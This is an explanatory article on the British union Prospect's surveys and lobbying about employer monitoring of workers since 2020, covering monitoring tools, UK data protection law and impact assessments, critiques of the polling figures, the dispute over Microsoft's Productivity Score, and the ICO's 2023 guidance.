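# Prospect union's surveys and campaigning on workplace monitoring

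## What is Prospect, and what rules governed the monitoring of staff in 2020?

Prospect is a British trade union for engineers, scientists, managers and other specialists. Since 2020 it has commissioned polls and run surveys on workplace monitoring, meaning an employer's use of technology to record or analyse what workers do. It has used the results to press the data protection regulator, employers and ministers for rules that give workers a say. The campaign began in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when millions of office workers started working from home and employers used software to monitor many of them there.

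### The union and its leaders

Prospect was formed in November 2001, when the Institution of Professionals, Managers and Specialists merged with the Engineers and Managers Association, according to Wikipedia's *Prospect (trade union)*. Prospect's *Annual Report 2025* puts its membership at 162,174 at the end of 2025, the most in its history. Members work in aviation, defence, energy, heritage, telecommunications, IT and the public services, and the union's branch for tech workers is now one of its largest. In its evidence to MPs on the *Employment Rights Bill* (2024), Prospect said that most of its members work in the private sector and that it is not affiliated to any political party.

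Bectu, the union for film, television, theatre and live events, joined Prospect on 1 January 2017. It is now a sector of Prospect but keeps its own name and website. Bectu says it has nearly 40,000 members, about a quarter of Prospect's total, and many of them are freelancers.

Mike Clancy, the general secretary, is Prospect's chief officer and its usual public voice. The government's profile page, *Mike Clancy*, also lists him as a council member of ACAS, the public body that conciliates in workplace disputes, and as a non-executive board member of the Department for Business and Trade. Andrew Pakes, who was research director in 2020 and later became deputy general secretary, did much of the early work on monitoring. Writing for the RSA, a London charity, in October 2020, he argued that monitoring tools were too diverse for blanket opposition and that a use acceptable in one job could be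 intrusive in another.

### How the tools work

Most monitoring software uses an agent, a small program that the employer installs on a work computer to report activity to a manager. According to the product round-up *The Best Employee Monitoring Software*, some vendors sell basically a timesheet with keystroke logging, screenshots and location tracking added, while others record everything the worker does on the machine. The employer typically first sorts applications and websites into productive and unproductive ones, so that time in a spreadsheet counts in a worker's favour and time on Facebook counts against them.

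Keystroke monitoring records what, how often or how fast a worker types. In a mild version, the employer sees only the number of keystrokes per hour or the minutes when nothing was typed. More intrusive versions let the employer read the text itself, which may include a password or a private message typed on the same machine.

Camera monitoring means using a webcam or other camera to check on a worker outside ordinary video meetings. One product, Sneek, takes webcam pictures of employees as often as every minute and uploads them for senior staff to see, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Monitor Remote Workers — Ethically*. When the worker is at home, the picture also shows the room and anyone else in it.

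Wearables are devices, such as badges and wristbands, with sensors that collect data about the person carrying them. Pakes described employers using them to check where people are. Some also measure movement or heart rate. An employer who collects these readings may be handling health data, for which the law sets stricter conditions.

Scoring software uses records that already exist. Prodoscore, an American product, connects to Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, customer databases and telephone systems, and turns each worker's emails, calendar entries and other activity into a performance score. It also indicates who is likely to quit. In *Employee Monitoring Tools Gain Traction*, published by SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, a manager at the recruitment business Tal Healthcare said the software appealed because she could not keep reminding each recruiter to send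 more emails and make more calls, and could not hire another manager to do it in a poor year. Such scores undercount reading and thinking, which leave very few records.

### Why home working raised demand

Employers had monitored staff long before 2020, through supermarket tills, CCTV and recorded calls. When staff worked from home, managers could no longer see them across the office, and vendors were quick to offer a substitute. In June 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, described many companies pitching tracking products to employers. The EFF called these products "bossware" and objected that they logged every click and keystroke, far more than managing a workforce required. The technology was already in place, and Pakes pointed to cheap video conferencing, cloud computing and the cameras built into most devices.

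The number of employers that bought the software is harder to establish. MIT Sloan Management Review wrote of thousands of companies "panic-buying" it. Tech.co's *I felt violated… but then I got used to it* cites a report that online searches for Hubstaff, one of the better-known products, rose 79% between March 2020 and June 2021, and that searches for its rival Teramind rose 116%. Searches show interest but are weak evidence of sales. Pakes's *Workplace digital monitoring and surveillance* (December 2020) cited a survey in which one in five employers were tracking workers online or planning to, a figure that combines the two groups.

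### What the law allowed

British law allowed employers to monitor staff, generally without needing their permission. The main controls were the Data Protection Act 2018 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied directly in Britain until the end of 2020 and has continued since as the UK GDPR. A log of one person's keystrokes or movements is personal data, so an employer who collected it had to meet the conditions in those laws.

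One condition was that employers had a lawful basis for monitoring, which is a justification from a fixed list in the GDPR. The law firm Cooley notes that employers often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh the business reason for monitoring against its effect on the worker. Consent is a weak alternative because it has to be freely given, and an employee who fears losing their job cannot easily refuse.

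The employer also had to tell workers what it was monitoring and why. Secret monitoring was defensible only in exceptional cases, such as a suspected crime where a warning would have harmed the investigation.

Finally, the monitoring had to be proportionate, meaning that its benefits had to justify the intrusion. In its long-standing guidance on staff data, the *Employment practices code*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggested that employers consider whether training or better supervision could achieve the same result. It also suggested they consider whether they could investigate particular incidents, or monitor only the areas of highest risk, instead of recording everyone all the time. In the ICO's view, significant intrusion into private life would not normally be justified unless the business faced a real risk of serious damage.

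Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights was also relevant. It protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, and applies most directly to public-sector employers. Pakes told members about it because monitoring now extended into their homes.

### The data protection impact assessment

Before any high-risk use of personal data, an employer had to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the risks to the people concerned. Under the ICO's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* (2018), tracking a person's location or behaviour required a DPIA if any of nine warning signs drawn up by European regulators was also present. Those signs include systematic monitoring and the use of data about vulnerable people, and the ICO noted that employees may count as vulnerable because they cannot easily object to what their employer does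 with their data. On that reading, most continuous keystroke monitoring of staff needed a DPIA in 2020, as did most tracking by wearables, which the ICO also classed as innovative technology. An employer who skipped a compulsory DPIA risked a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of global turnover, whichever was higher.

The process has seven steps, which the regulator explains in the ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?*:

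1. Identify the need for a DPIA. The employer checks the plan against the ICO's list of high-risk uses and, if it decides that no DPIA is necessary, records why.
2. Describe the processing: what data the employer will collect, how, for what purpose, who will see it and how long the employer will keep it.
3. Consider consultation. The employer seeks the views of workers or their representatives, or records a good reason for not doing so. How far this amounts to a duty to consult later became a point of dispute.
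4. Assess necessity and proportionality, by asking whether the plan will achieve its purpose and whether there is another reasonable way to do so.
5. Identify and assess the risks. The employer judges both the likelihood and the severity of harms such as discrimination, financial loss or loss of control over personal data.
6. Identify measures to reduce the risks, for example collecting less, deleting it sooner, choosing a different technology or letting people opt out.
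7. Sign off and record the outcome, including any risk that remains and any advice the employer decided not to follow.

An employer may accept some remaining risk, but if that risk is still high, it must consult the ICO before starting. In 2018 the ICO said it would reply within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, and it could ban the processing. But it expected to see only a small share of DPIAs. Employers did not have to publish them, so a worker could be monitored without seeing the assessment meant to justify it.

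### The regulator and its ageing code

The ICO investigates complaints, audits organisations, issues guidance and can impose fines. Its guidance, including the Employment Practices Code, explains the law without adding new obligations. Employers could comply with the law in other ways, but the ICO warned that it was likely to cite the relevant parts of the Code in any enforcement action. Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions, said in its briefing *The Employment Practices Data Protection Code* that nobody could enforce the Code directly, but courts and tribunals could take it as evidence. In the ICO's later guidance, *Data protection and monitoring workers* (2023), "should" marks advice that an employer ought to follow unless there is a good reason not to. An employer that takes a different approach must be able to show that it is lawful.

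The ICO's Code dated from 2011 and explained the Data Protection Act 1998, which Parliament replaced in 2018. Its examples of monitoring include checking telephone logs for calls to premium-rate lines, and its section on electronic communications covers faxes. But it had long been a key reference for personnel managers and lawyers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *ICO Employment Practices Code to be updated*.

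By 2020 the Code's advice on assessing the impact of monitoring was out of date. It recommended an "impact assessment" before monitoring, but this was optional and much lighter than a DPIA. The ICO advised that "a simple mental evaluation" would often be enough. An employer who relied on the Code in 2020 could easily have concluded that a few minutes' thought was enough in cases where the law had required a documented assessment since May 2018. The ICO accepted in its *Call for views on employment practices and data protection* (2021) that the Code needed updating, and it published a replacement for the monitoring part in October 2023.

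The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The seven DPIA steps remain in guidance that is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

### Why poll people outside the union?

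Prospect began this campaign by commissioning the polling company YouGov to survey workers in general, although it has often surveyed its own members on other subjects. Its members are specialists in particular industries who have chosen to join a union, so their answers can guide the union's bargaining but cannot represent the whole workforce. A minister or an employers' group could also dismiss members' answers as coming from people already inclined to complain. Prospect wanted rules that would cover everyone at work, and most British employees do not belong to a union.

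The research was probably also partly intended to help recruitment. Prospect told MPs in 2024 that it was "determinedly focused" on showing its relevance to workers in industries where union membership is unusual, and research on a worry that many of them share can help show this. The union has widened some of its own surveys for similar reasons. In 2025 it opened a survey of heritage workers to non-members to strengthen its evidence for campaigning, and received more than 2,200 responses. An open survey is weaker evidence than a poll because people with the strongest feelings are the most likely to fill it in, whereas a polling company selects and weights its respondents to resemble the population it is studying.

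Polls can miss monitoring because workers can report only what they know about, and Pakes observed that monitoring often happens without the employee's knowledge. Many of the people YouGov questioned in 2020 had never heard of the tools until the pollster explained them, so their answers are better evidence of how people would feel about monitoring than of how common it was.

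## What did Prospect's surveys find, and how were they reported?

Since 2020 Prospect has published results on monitoring from at least six surveys. The polling companies YouGov and Opinium surveyed workers in general for four of them, and Prospect itself ran two surveys of tech workers.

| Fieldwork | Pollster | Population | Sample | Main result on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | YouGov | British workers | About 1,800, online | 80% uncomfortable with camera monitoring, 66% with keystroke monitoring |
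| 1–7 April 2021 | Opinium | UK workers | 2,428 | About one in four home workers said their employer had introduced monitoring |
| 19–22 October 2021 | Opinium | UK workers | 2,424 | 32% said their employer monitored them at work; 13% of home workers reported cameras |
| Summer 2022 | Prospect | Tech workers, members and non-members | 376 | One in five reported monitoring |
| May 2023 | Opinium | Workers | Over 1,100 | 69% uncomfortable with camera monitoring at home, 59% with keystroke monitoring |
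| August 2025 | Prospect | Tech workers, mostly members | Just over 250 | 30% said their employer used digital tools to monitor activity or attendance |

The table does not include Prospect's much larger annual member survey, which drew 5,821 responses in early 2026. Prospect's *Members' briefing* (2026) covers members' experience of AI but gives no figure for monitoring.

### What workers thought in 2020

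The YouGov poll was mainly about attitudes. Prospect's *Workers are not prepared for the future of working from home* reports that only 32% of workers had heard of keystroke and camera monitoring, and 26% had heard of tracking by wearables. Camera monitoring was the least popular, with 80% saying they would be uncomfortable with it and 64% very uncomfortable. The figures were 66% and 44% for keystroke monitoring, and 74% and 61% for wearables.

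Remote workers were more uncomfortable with all three. *Finding the off switch* (Pakes, 2020) reports that 75% of them would be uncomfortable with keystroke monitoring, 85% with cameras and 83% with wearables. The question was less hypothetical for them, since the camera would be in their own home.

About half of workers (48%) thought monitoring software would damage their relationship with their manager, rising to 62% among those aged 18 to 24. Prospect also reported that 32% of remote workers would be more comfortable with the software if unions or worker representatives were involved in discussions about introducing it. The union took this as some evidence that consultation reduces apprehension. This evidence is fairly modest, because about two-thirds of remote workers did not give that answer, and a worker who feels "more comfortable" may still object.

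Prospect's announcement left out a result more favourable to monitoring. Almost half of respondents said monitoring software would have a positive effect on their own productivity, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation story that Tonight ran as *Productivity tool or intrusion?* (2020). The reporter had interviewed Pakes and seems to have seen fuller results, because the story gave other details missing from the announcement, such as that 75% of workers were wary of algorithms that evaluate candidates for jobs and promotions. But the productivity figure comes from that story alone, and the trade title Workplace Insight complained in *People not fully aware of remote work monitoring tech* that the union had not made the poll's methodology available.

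If the figure is right, it is consistent with the rest of the poll, since a worker can expect to type more under observation and still resent it. The figure would weaken any claim that workers saw monitoring as useless, and it would matter to an employer deciding whether to buy the software.

### Did monitoring rise in 2021?

In 2021 Prospect began publishing figures on how many workers said they were being monitored. *New protections needed to stop employer surveillance of remote workers* (2021) reported that the share of workers monitored at work had risen from 24% in April to 32% in October, and the share of home workers monitored by camera from 5% to 13%.

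Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first of these rises. If both polls were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 2,428 + 0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 2,424) ≈ 0.0128,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, so the rise was 8 points, plus or minus about 2.5. Neither poll was a simple random sample, and weighting usually widens the margin. For the April poll Opinium interviewed 4,005 people, of whom 2,428 were workers, and weighted the results to match the nation, including its votes in the EU referendum and the 2019 election. Even a margin half as wide again would leave a clear rise.

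More seriously, the two polls may not have measured the same thing. Prospect (2021) first reported the April result as one in four *home workers* saying their employer had introduced monitoring of employees. By November the union was presenting that figure as the share of *workers* who were monitored at work. A home worker whose firm monitored only its call centre could have said yes to the April version and no to the November one. A warehouse worker with a tracking wristband would have counted in November but not in April.

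Opinium may have asked everyone the same question both times, with Prospect describing it loosely in the spring. Neither announcement gives the question's wording. If the April figure did cover only home workers, the two figures would describe different groups, which matters more than April's smaller sample. Even with only 600 home workers in April, the margin of error on the 8-point rise would be about 4 points.

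The rise in camera monitoring is also unlikely to be due to chance. Prospect did not say how many home workers were in each poll, but if there were 600 each time, 5% would be 30 people and 13% would be 78, a rise of 8 points, plus or minus about 3. The more likely problem is that the home workers polled in October were a different group from those polled in April. BBC News' *'The way my boss monitored me at home was creepy'* noted official research suggesting that fewer people worked exclusively from home as Covid restrictions eased. If employers who had invested in remote working and tools to manage it were slower to call their staff back, the share of home workers monitored by camera would have risen even if no employer had installed new cameras. Some respondents may also have counted it as monitoring when a manager insisted on cameras during ordinary video meetings.

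Younger workers reported far more monitoring than older ones. Among those aged 18 to 34, 48% said their employer monitored them at work, and 20% said it used cameras. If that age group makes up about a third of the workforce, the rate among older workers must have been around 24%. The 20% covers young workers in all types of workplace, so it may include ordinary cameras in shops and warehouses.

These figures leave out monitoring that workers had not noticed, as Prospect acknowledged in LabourList's *Surveillance isn't new*. The BBC interviewed a Sheffield engineer, whom it called Chris, whose employer had told staff to connect their own computers to more powerful machines in the office. A survey would have recorded him as unmonitored until he came in one day and found everybody's desktops on display there, including what they were watching on YouTube.

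Reports of monitoring could also have risen faster than monitoring itself as workers learned about the tools. Only a third of workers had heard of the main ones in September 2020, and after another year of press stories, more would have recognised what was on their work laptops.

The October poll is more reliable where it asked for opinions. It found that 52% of workers wanted to ban employers from using webcams to monitor people working from home, 28% wanted the practice heavily regulated, and 8% thought employers should decide for themselves. Support for restrictions extended beyond the union's natural supporters, with 74% of Conservative voters favouring either a ban or heavy regulation.

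### The tech workers and the 2023 poll

Prospect launched a sector for tech workers on the day it published the October results, and argued that monitoring was a particular problem in industries like theirs, which have many young and remote staff and few union members. Its own survey the following summer did not really support this. Prospect (2022) found that one in five of 376 tech workers were monitored, well below the 32% Opinium had found among workers in general, although 92% of the tech workers had remote or hybrid jobs. The questions may have differed between the surveys, and many respondents may not have known whether they were monitored, since only 11% were very sure what data their employer collected about them and why, and more than two in five were unsure.

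Computer Weekly's *One in five tech workers subject to workplace surveillance* also reported that non-members were more likely to be monitored than union members. That fits the union's case, but one in five of the 376 respondents is about 75 people, and splitting them by membership leaves small groups. The difference also does not show that unions prevent monitoring, since members and non-members may work for different employers.

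For a random sample of 376, the margin of error on a result of 20% would be about 4 percentage points either way. That margin does not account for bias in who chose to answer, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias. A survey like this can show that monitoring happens in the industry and what bothers the people who report it, but it cannot give a reliable rate for the industry.

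Prospect's next survey of tech workers, *Tech Workers Survey, Autumn 2025* (2025), covered just over 250 people. The union recommended caution in interpreting the results and said that the survey seemed to have too many respondents from large companies and too few from small ones. About 30% agreed that their employer used digital tools to monitor activity or attendance. The later question was about the employer's practices, whether or not they applied to the respondent, so this figure does not show a rise from one in five in 2022.

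Between these two surveys, Prospect used Opinium again for another poll. Prospect's *Public call for government regulation of generative AI at work* (2023) dates the poll to May 2023 and describes the respondents only as workers. Of these, 71% would be uncomfortable with wearables that tracked their location (15% would be comfortable), 69% with cameras at home (14% comfortable) and 59% with keystroke monitoring (22% comfortable).

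Discomfort with all three methods was lower than in 2020, and for cameras it fell by 11 points, too much to be explained by sampling error. Workers may have got used to the idea, but YouGov ran the first poll and Opinium the second, and a different panel or a more prominent neutral option could account for much of the change. In both years, large majorities disliked all three methods.

### Why other surveys give such different figures

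Estimates of how many workers are monitored range from about one in five to three in five, mainly because the pollsters counted different things. The think tank IPPR warned in *Watching me, watching you* of "prominent data gaps" about who is affected and to what extent.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect, October 2021 | 2,424 UK workers | Monitoring at work now | 32% |
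| TUC, 2021 | 2,209 workers in England and Wales | Any surveillance or monitoring at work in the past year | 60% |
| ICO, August 2023 | 1,012 UK adults, working or not | Belief that a current or former employer had monitored them in any of nine ways | 19% |
| Chartered Management Institute, 2025 | Over 900 managers | Whether the manager's organisation monitored staff online | About one in three |

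The highest figure comes from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. *Workers say no to increased surveillance since COVID-19* reported that 60% of workers had experienced some form of "surveillance and monitoring" in the past year, up from 53% in 2020. The TUC commissioned the poll in December 2021, according to *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*. Opinium had found 32% for Prospect only about two months earlier, and monitoring cannot have nearly doubled in that time, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions and samples. The TUC's rates for particular methods were much lower, at 24% for monitoring of staff devices and 14% for monitoring of phone calls, because a total for "any form" rises with each method a survey includes.

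The lowest figure, 19%, is therefore surprising. It comes from a poll of people who believed that an employer had monitored them, which the ICO (2023) commissioned from Survation to accompany new guidance for employers. The poll listed nine methods of monitoring, including clocking in and out, and also asked about former employers, both of which should have raised the total. The figure is low partly because Survation questioned all adults, including the retired, and only 11% of those aged 55 and over said yes. That cannot be the whole reason, because the rate was only 25% among those aged 25 to 34, about half of what Prospect had found for workers under 35.

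The contrast is greatest for cameras. Of the people who told Survation that an employer had monitored them, 10% mentioned screenshots or webcam footage. That is about 2% of all adults surveyed, or about 19 people. Prospect's 13% was a share of home workers only, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the ICO's result is a reason to treat 13% as a high estimate.

The ICO's poll supports Prospect's findings on attitudes to monitoring. It found that 77% of people would consider screenshots or webcam footage intrusive, and 57% would be uncomfortable taking a new job if they knew the employer would monitor them. The two polls differ on age. Prospect found that young people were the most worried about relations with their managers, but in the ICO's poll people aged 18 to 24 were the least likely to find monitoring intrusive, at 60%.

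The Chartered Management Institute (CMI), a professional body, surveyed managers instead. CMI's *Highlights* (2025) announced that a third of UK employers were using "bossware", but the figure was the share of managers who said their organisation monitored staff. Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025) put it at 36% for on-site staff, 32% for hybrid teams and 30% for remote staff. Large employers have more managers to poll, so the result leans towards them. The most common methods were tracking log-in times and browser history, and screen recording was much rarer. Managers should know more than their staff about what the employer has installed, but ITPro's *The rise of 'bossware' means workers have nowhere to hide from management* reported that the share who did not know what tracking their company did was nearly as large as the share who said it monitored staff.

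Comparing figures like these can easily create a false trend. *UK government issues consultation on workplace monitoring technologies*, a 2026 post on the law blog Employment Law Worldview, cited the managers' survey as showing that one in three organisations monitored their employees' digital activity, "up from 1 in 5 in 2023". The earlier figure looks very much like the ICO's 19%. If so, the post compares a share of the public with a share of managers, which cannot show whether monitoring increased.

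A poll by another large union, the GMB, also needs careful reading. GMB's *Half workers worried AI will take their job* (2026) says that 48% of workers reported bosses using AI to track them or their colleagues, but only 29% said their employer had introduced AI. The 48% is probably a share of that smaller group, which would be about 14% of all respondents.

### How the press reported the polls

The 2020 poll got wide coverage, including from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, HuffPost UK and trade publications for IT and security staff. Most reporters stayed close to the union's announcement and repeated Mike Clancy's remark that monitoring at home may "sound like a dystopia".

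Prospect's website gives the figure for wearables as 74%, but HuffPost UK, Tonight, Computer Weekly's *Employees overwhelmingly hostile to workplace monitoring tech* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Union Warns of Surge in Employee Monitoring at Home* all give 76%. Four newsrooms are unlikely to have made the same typing error, so Prospect probably sent journalists a different version from the one it put online. The two-point gap makes no practical difference. HuffPost UK also reported that union involvement would reassure 27% of remote workers, where Prospect's website has 32%. This gap matters a little more because the figure supports the union's central demand. Verdict, a technology site, described the findings as the concerns of Prospect's own members, which lost the union the advantage of having paid for a poll of workers in general.

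In 2021, the main change was that news reports applied figures Prospect had given for all workers to people working at home. Prospect's 32% referred to workers monitored "at work", wherever that was. BBC News wrote that firms were monitoring 32% of *home workers*, and TechRadar's *A surprisingly high number of home workers are being subjected to webcam* applied the figure to people "working remotely". ITPro's *A third of UK workers are surveilled by employers* reported the 32% correctly but described the 48% of young workers as monitored at home. Prospect had invited the confusion by putting a headline about remote workers above a first sentence about all workers. The BBC's version fits the April announcement, which was about home workers, so it is possible that the BBC had the population right and Prospect's summary did not.

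Other errors were smaller. Infosecurity Magazine gave the April figure for cameras as 6% instead of 5%, and wrote that 8% of respondents wanted employees to decide on the use of cameras, when it should have said employers. ITPro's *Union urges ministers to give remote workers a 'right to disconnect'* gives the April sample as 2,248, apparently swapping two digits of the 2,428 reported by both Prospect and Personnel Today's *Give remote workers right to disconnect, urges union*.

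Computer Weekly followed the campaign for longest and twice confused tech workers with workers in general. Its article *Workers 'deeply uncomfortable' with digital surveillance at work* called the May 2023 respondents "technology workers", perhaps because Prospect had introduced itself as a "leading tech trade union". The same article cited the 2022 survey of tech workers as showing that one in five workers of all kinds were subject to monitoring software.

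Prospect itself made the mistake that most favoured its campaign. It wrote in a LabourList article that 80% of workers wanted a ban on using webcams to monitor remote staff, but that figure combined the 52% who wanted a ban with the 28% who wanted heavy regulation.

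## What did Prospect ask of the data protection regulator, and what did it get?

Prospect asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to update its guidance, to expect employers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using any monitoring software, and to make clear that employers had to consult their staff. The ICO published new guidance on monitoring in October 2023, but treated consultation mainly as good practice.

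### Microsoft's Productivity Score

Prospect's campaign reached the regulator through a dispute over Productivity Score, a feature of Microsoft's office software, Microsoft 365. Microsoft made the feature generally available in October 2020. It gave each organisation a score out of 800, with up to 100 points in each of eight categories. Five categories measured how staff used the software, for example for meetings and shared documents, and three measured the state of devices, networks and apps.

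Critics objected to a Microsoft feature that listed employees by name with their activity over 28 days. Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, pointed out that managers could see on how many days an employee had sent emails or used chat, according to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*. That is less detailed than a count of "how many emails they send", as the headline of Cuthbertson's 2020 article for the Independent, *Microsoft tool lets employers watch staff and award 'productivity scores'*, put it. Pakes also mentioned reply times in *'Productivity' in a pandemic*, for the website Left Foot Forward, but he was describing other companies' products as well as Microsoft's.

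Microsoft (2020) insisted in its launch announcement that the feature was "not a work monitoring tool". Only staff with a reporting role or higher could open it, and the employer could hide or remove the names. PoliticsHome's *Bosses Can Use Snooping Software To Track Home Workers* reported that Microsoft stressed the function was opt-in, whereas ITPro reported that employers could see individual data by default. Both could be true if employers had to switch the tool on but then saw names unless they hid them.

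Prospect launched a petition calling on Microsoft to turn the feature off by default, or at least to limit it to anonymous totals. On 1 December 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it was removing user names and would report the five measures of staff activity only for the organisation as a whole. The three technical measures kept device identifiers so that IT staff could trace faults. These changes largely met the petition's fallback demand. Microsoft also said they would ensure that nobody could use the tool to monitor individual employees, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier denial.

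It is unclear how much Prospect contributed to Microsoft's change. Microsoft credited "feedback over the last week" without saying whose, and Christl and the national press had objected by 25 November. A later Computer Weekly article attributed the change to a backlash from "campaigners and unions".

### The letter of December 2020

On 10 December, nine days after Microsoft's announcement, Prospect published a letter to Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner. The union now presented Productivity Score as a symptom of a wider problem. Vumetric's *UK union pens letter to data watchdog on icky workplace monitoring systems* (2020) quotes the letter as calling it "the mainstreaming of online monitoring tools".

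The signatories included three opposition MPs: Chi Onwurah, Labour's shadow digital minister; Zarah Sultana, a Labour member of the Science and Technology Committee; and Kirsten Oswald of the SNP. PoliticsHome described the MPs as a cross-party group but named none from the governing Conservative Party. The other signatories included Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, a think tank; Professor Lina Dencik of Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab; Ivana Bartoletti of Women Leading in AI; and Allison Gardner, who worked on AI ethics at Keele University.

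The letter made three requests:

- Employers should carry out a DPIA before introducing any monitoring software that uses personal data.
- The ICO should update the Employment Practices Code.
- The ICO should review its guidance on how to conduct a DPIA, with what Prospect (2020) summarised as an emphasis on transparency, consent and the involvement of workers and unions.

The letter received less press coverage than the September poll. PoliticsHome reported it as an exclusive, and six days later its sister magazine Holyrood published nearly the same story, Proctor's *ICO urged to protect workers from surveillance software* (2020). Both reported a call for "new rules", which overstated what ICO guidance could provide. The political response lasted longer, and in January 2021 Labour made its own call for an updated Code, which Prospect welcomed in *Workers have a right to know when they are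 being digitally monitored* (2021).

### Did the law already require consultation?

Prospect maintained that employers already had a legal duty to consult staff and that the ICO needed only to say so clearly. According to Computer Weekly, Pakes told an online panel in June 2020 that an employer who had not consulted staff as part of a DPIA had not done a DPIA at all.

He was relying on Article 35(9) of the GDPR, which is also in the UK GDPR under the heading *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*. It says that "where appropriate" the controller, which here means the employer, "shall" ask workers or their representatives for their views on what it plans to do with their data. The duty is "without prejudice to the protection of commercial or public interests" or to security.

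The word "shall" supports Pakes, because it makes seeking workers' views a legal duty wherever doing so is appropriate. The employer first decides whether it is appropriate, but the ICO or a court could disagree. An employer investigating a suspected theft could reasonably say that asking staff first would warn the thief. It would struggle to justify not asking them about routine keystroke monitoring, since it has to tell them about that anyway.

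The text gives workers less than Pakes suggested. He spoke of consulting workers "and their representatives", but the law uses "or", so an employer can ask staff directly and leave out the union. The employer also only has to seek views, so it need not negotiate and can go ahead even if most of the staff object.

His claim that there would be no DPIA at all is overstated. Article 35 lists the minimum contents of a DPIA in a separate paragraph, and workers' views are not among them. An employer who wrongly failed to ask for those views would probably have broken Article 35(9) but would still have a DPIA, though perhaps a poor one.

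In his Left Foot Forward article, Pakes wrote more cautiously that an employer who used individual data from Productivity Score without consulting workers "could be in breach" of the regulations. But that December he told Prospect members that they had a right to be consulted over high-risk monitoring, without mentioning the words "where appropriate".

### The ICO's consultations

Eight months after the letter, on 12 August 2021, the ICO opened a call for views on replacing the Code. Pakes welcomed the consultation in Computer Weekly's *ICO consults public on personal data in employment practices* (2021), and asked for guidance confirming that workers and unions had a right to be consulted on how employers introduced and used monitoring software. Another union, United Tech and Allied Workers, wanted simple guidance and a say for employees. James Farrar of the App Drivers and Couriers Union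 said he would rather the regulator took enforcement action against gig-economy companies.

The call closed on 21 October with 144 written responses. Those about monitoring most often discussed remote office workers, and several trade unions stressed the importance of seeking workers' views in a DPIA. In its reply that December, the ICO called monitoring a priority but ruled out a new code of practice. It thought guidance called a "code" without the legal status of one would confuse people, and planned a collection of web pages instead.

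Prospect restated its position on 5 November, when it published its second Opinium poll of the year. It now wanted the ICO to ensure that employers *always* consulted employees about new monitoring technology and were fully transparent about its use. The demand for consultation went beyond Article 35(9), which has an exception. Prospect also reported that union members were twice as likely as non-members to be consulted about new technology at work. That may partly reflect where members work, since an employer that recognises a union already has someone to consult.

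The ICO published its draft, *Employment practices* (2022), in October 2022 and took comments until 20 January 2023. In it, the regulator said employers "should" seek and document the views of workers or their representatives unless there was a good reason not to. The regulator already asked for much the same in its general DPIA guidance.

Only 38 responses came in, including 14 from employers, three from organisations representing workers and one from a trade union that the ICO did not name, according to its *Consultation on draft employment practices and data protection*. There is no known public record of a submission by Prospect to either exercise. But Pakes said in August 2021 that work was under way to make sure workers' voices were represented, so the union may well have contributed to the first.

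Some respondents asked the ICO whether consultation was a legal requirement, and one argued that the burden of consulting might prevent monitoring altogether. The ICO's response was a step backwards for a union seeking a right to be consulted. The ICO said that by "consulting" it had meant that employers should tell workers about their plans and discuss them, and it changed the heading "Do we need to consult workers?" to "Should we discuss the introduction of monitoring with our workers?"

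The ICO slightly strengthened the text beneath the heading. It named trade unions as an example of workers' representatives, and changed "may" to "should" where it described employers seeking views as part of a DPIA. It added that employers should involve workers early in the planning.

Elsewhere the ICO softened the draft. It had told employers they "must not" secretly film or record staff in places such as toilets and changing rooms, but changed this to "should not" in the final version. It had also advised employers to avoid relying on legitimate interests if some workers were likely to object to the monitoring. After respondents complained that this misrepresented the right to object, the ICO wrote that legitimate interests "may not be the most appropriate" basis in such cases.

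### What the 2023 guidance asks of employers

The ICO published the final version on 3 October 2023. Throughout the ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* (2023), "must" marks a legal requirement, "should" firm advice and "could" an option. Prospect's main demands compare with it as follows:

| Prospect's demand | Employers must | Employers should | Employers could |
|---|---|---|---|
| A DPIA before any monitoring software | Do one if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk | Do one in other cases too, or document the decision not to | Use it to check whether workers would expect or object to the monitoring |
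| Workers always consulted, with unions involved | Consider discussing the monitoring of computers and other devices with workers or their representatives | Ask workers or their representatives what they think and record the answers, or record why they did not ask | No option given |
| Full transparency | Tell workers what data they collect, how and why, except in rare cases of covert monitoring | Let workers see and challenge the results | Use the intranet or signs to remind workers of the monitoring |

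Prospect did best on transparency, although most of what the ICO said employers "must" do on this was already law. On consultation, the ICO came closest to imposing a firm duty for device monitoring, which includes web browsing, screenshots, keystrokes and webcams. It said employers "must" consider discussing their plans, so an employer can decide against discussion and still comply. The ICO also advised that a representative sample of workers should help to assess whether device monitoring was necessary.

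The ICO's general statement that employers "should" consult is arguably too weak. The ICO defines "should" as marking something that legislation does not require, but under Article 35(9) an employer "shall" consult when a DPIA is compulsory and consultation is appropriate. An employer who reads the guidance quickly could mistake this conditional duty for advice. In practice the difference may be small, because the ICO expects any employer who does not consult to record a clear explanation.

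Prospect wanted more emphasis on consent, but the ICO gave this little support in its guidance, where it describes consent as usually inappropriate at work. Oddly, the ICO used consent as an example of a lawful basis in the press release announcing the guidance.

The ICO took up several of the union's concerns. It warned that people expect more privacy at home and that monitoring home workers may capture family life. It said employers should account for this in a data protection impact assessment and consider other members of the household. Respondents had asked whether different rules applied at home, and the ICO answered that the same data protection obligations applied everywhere.

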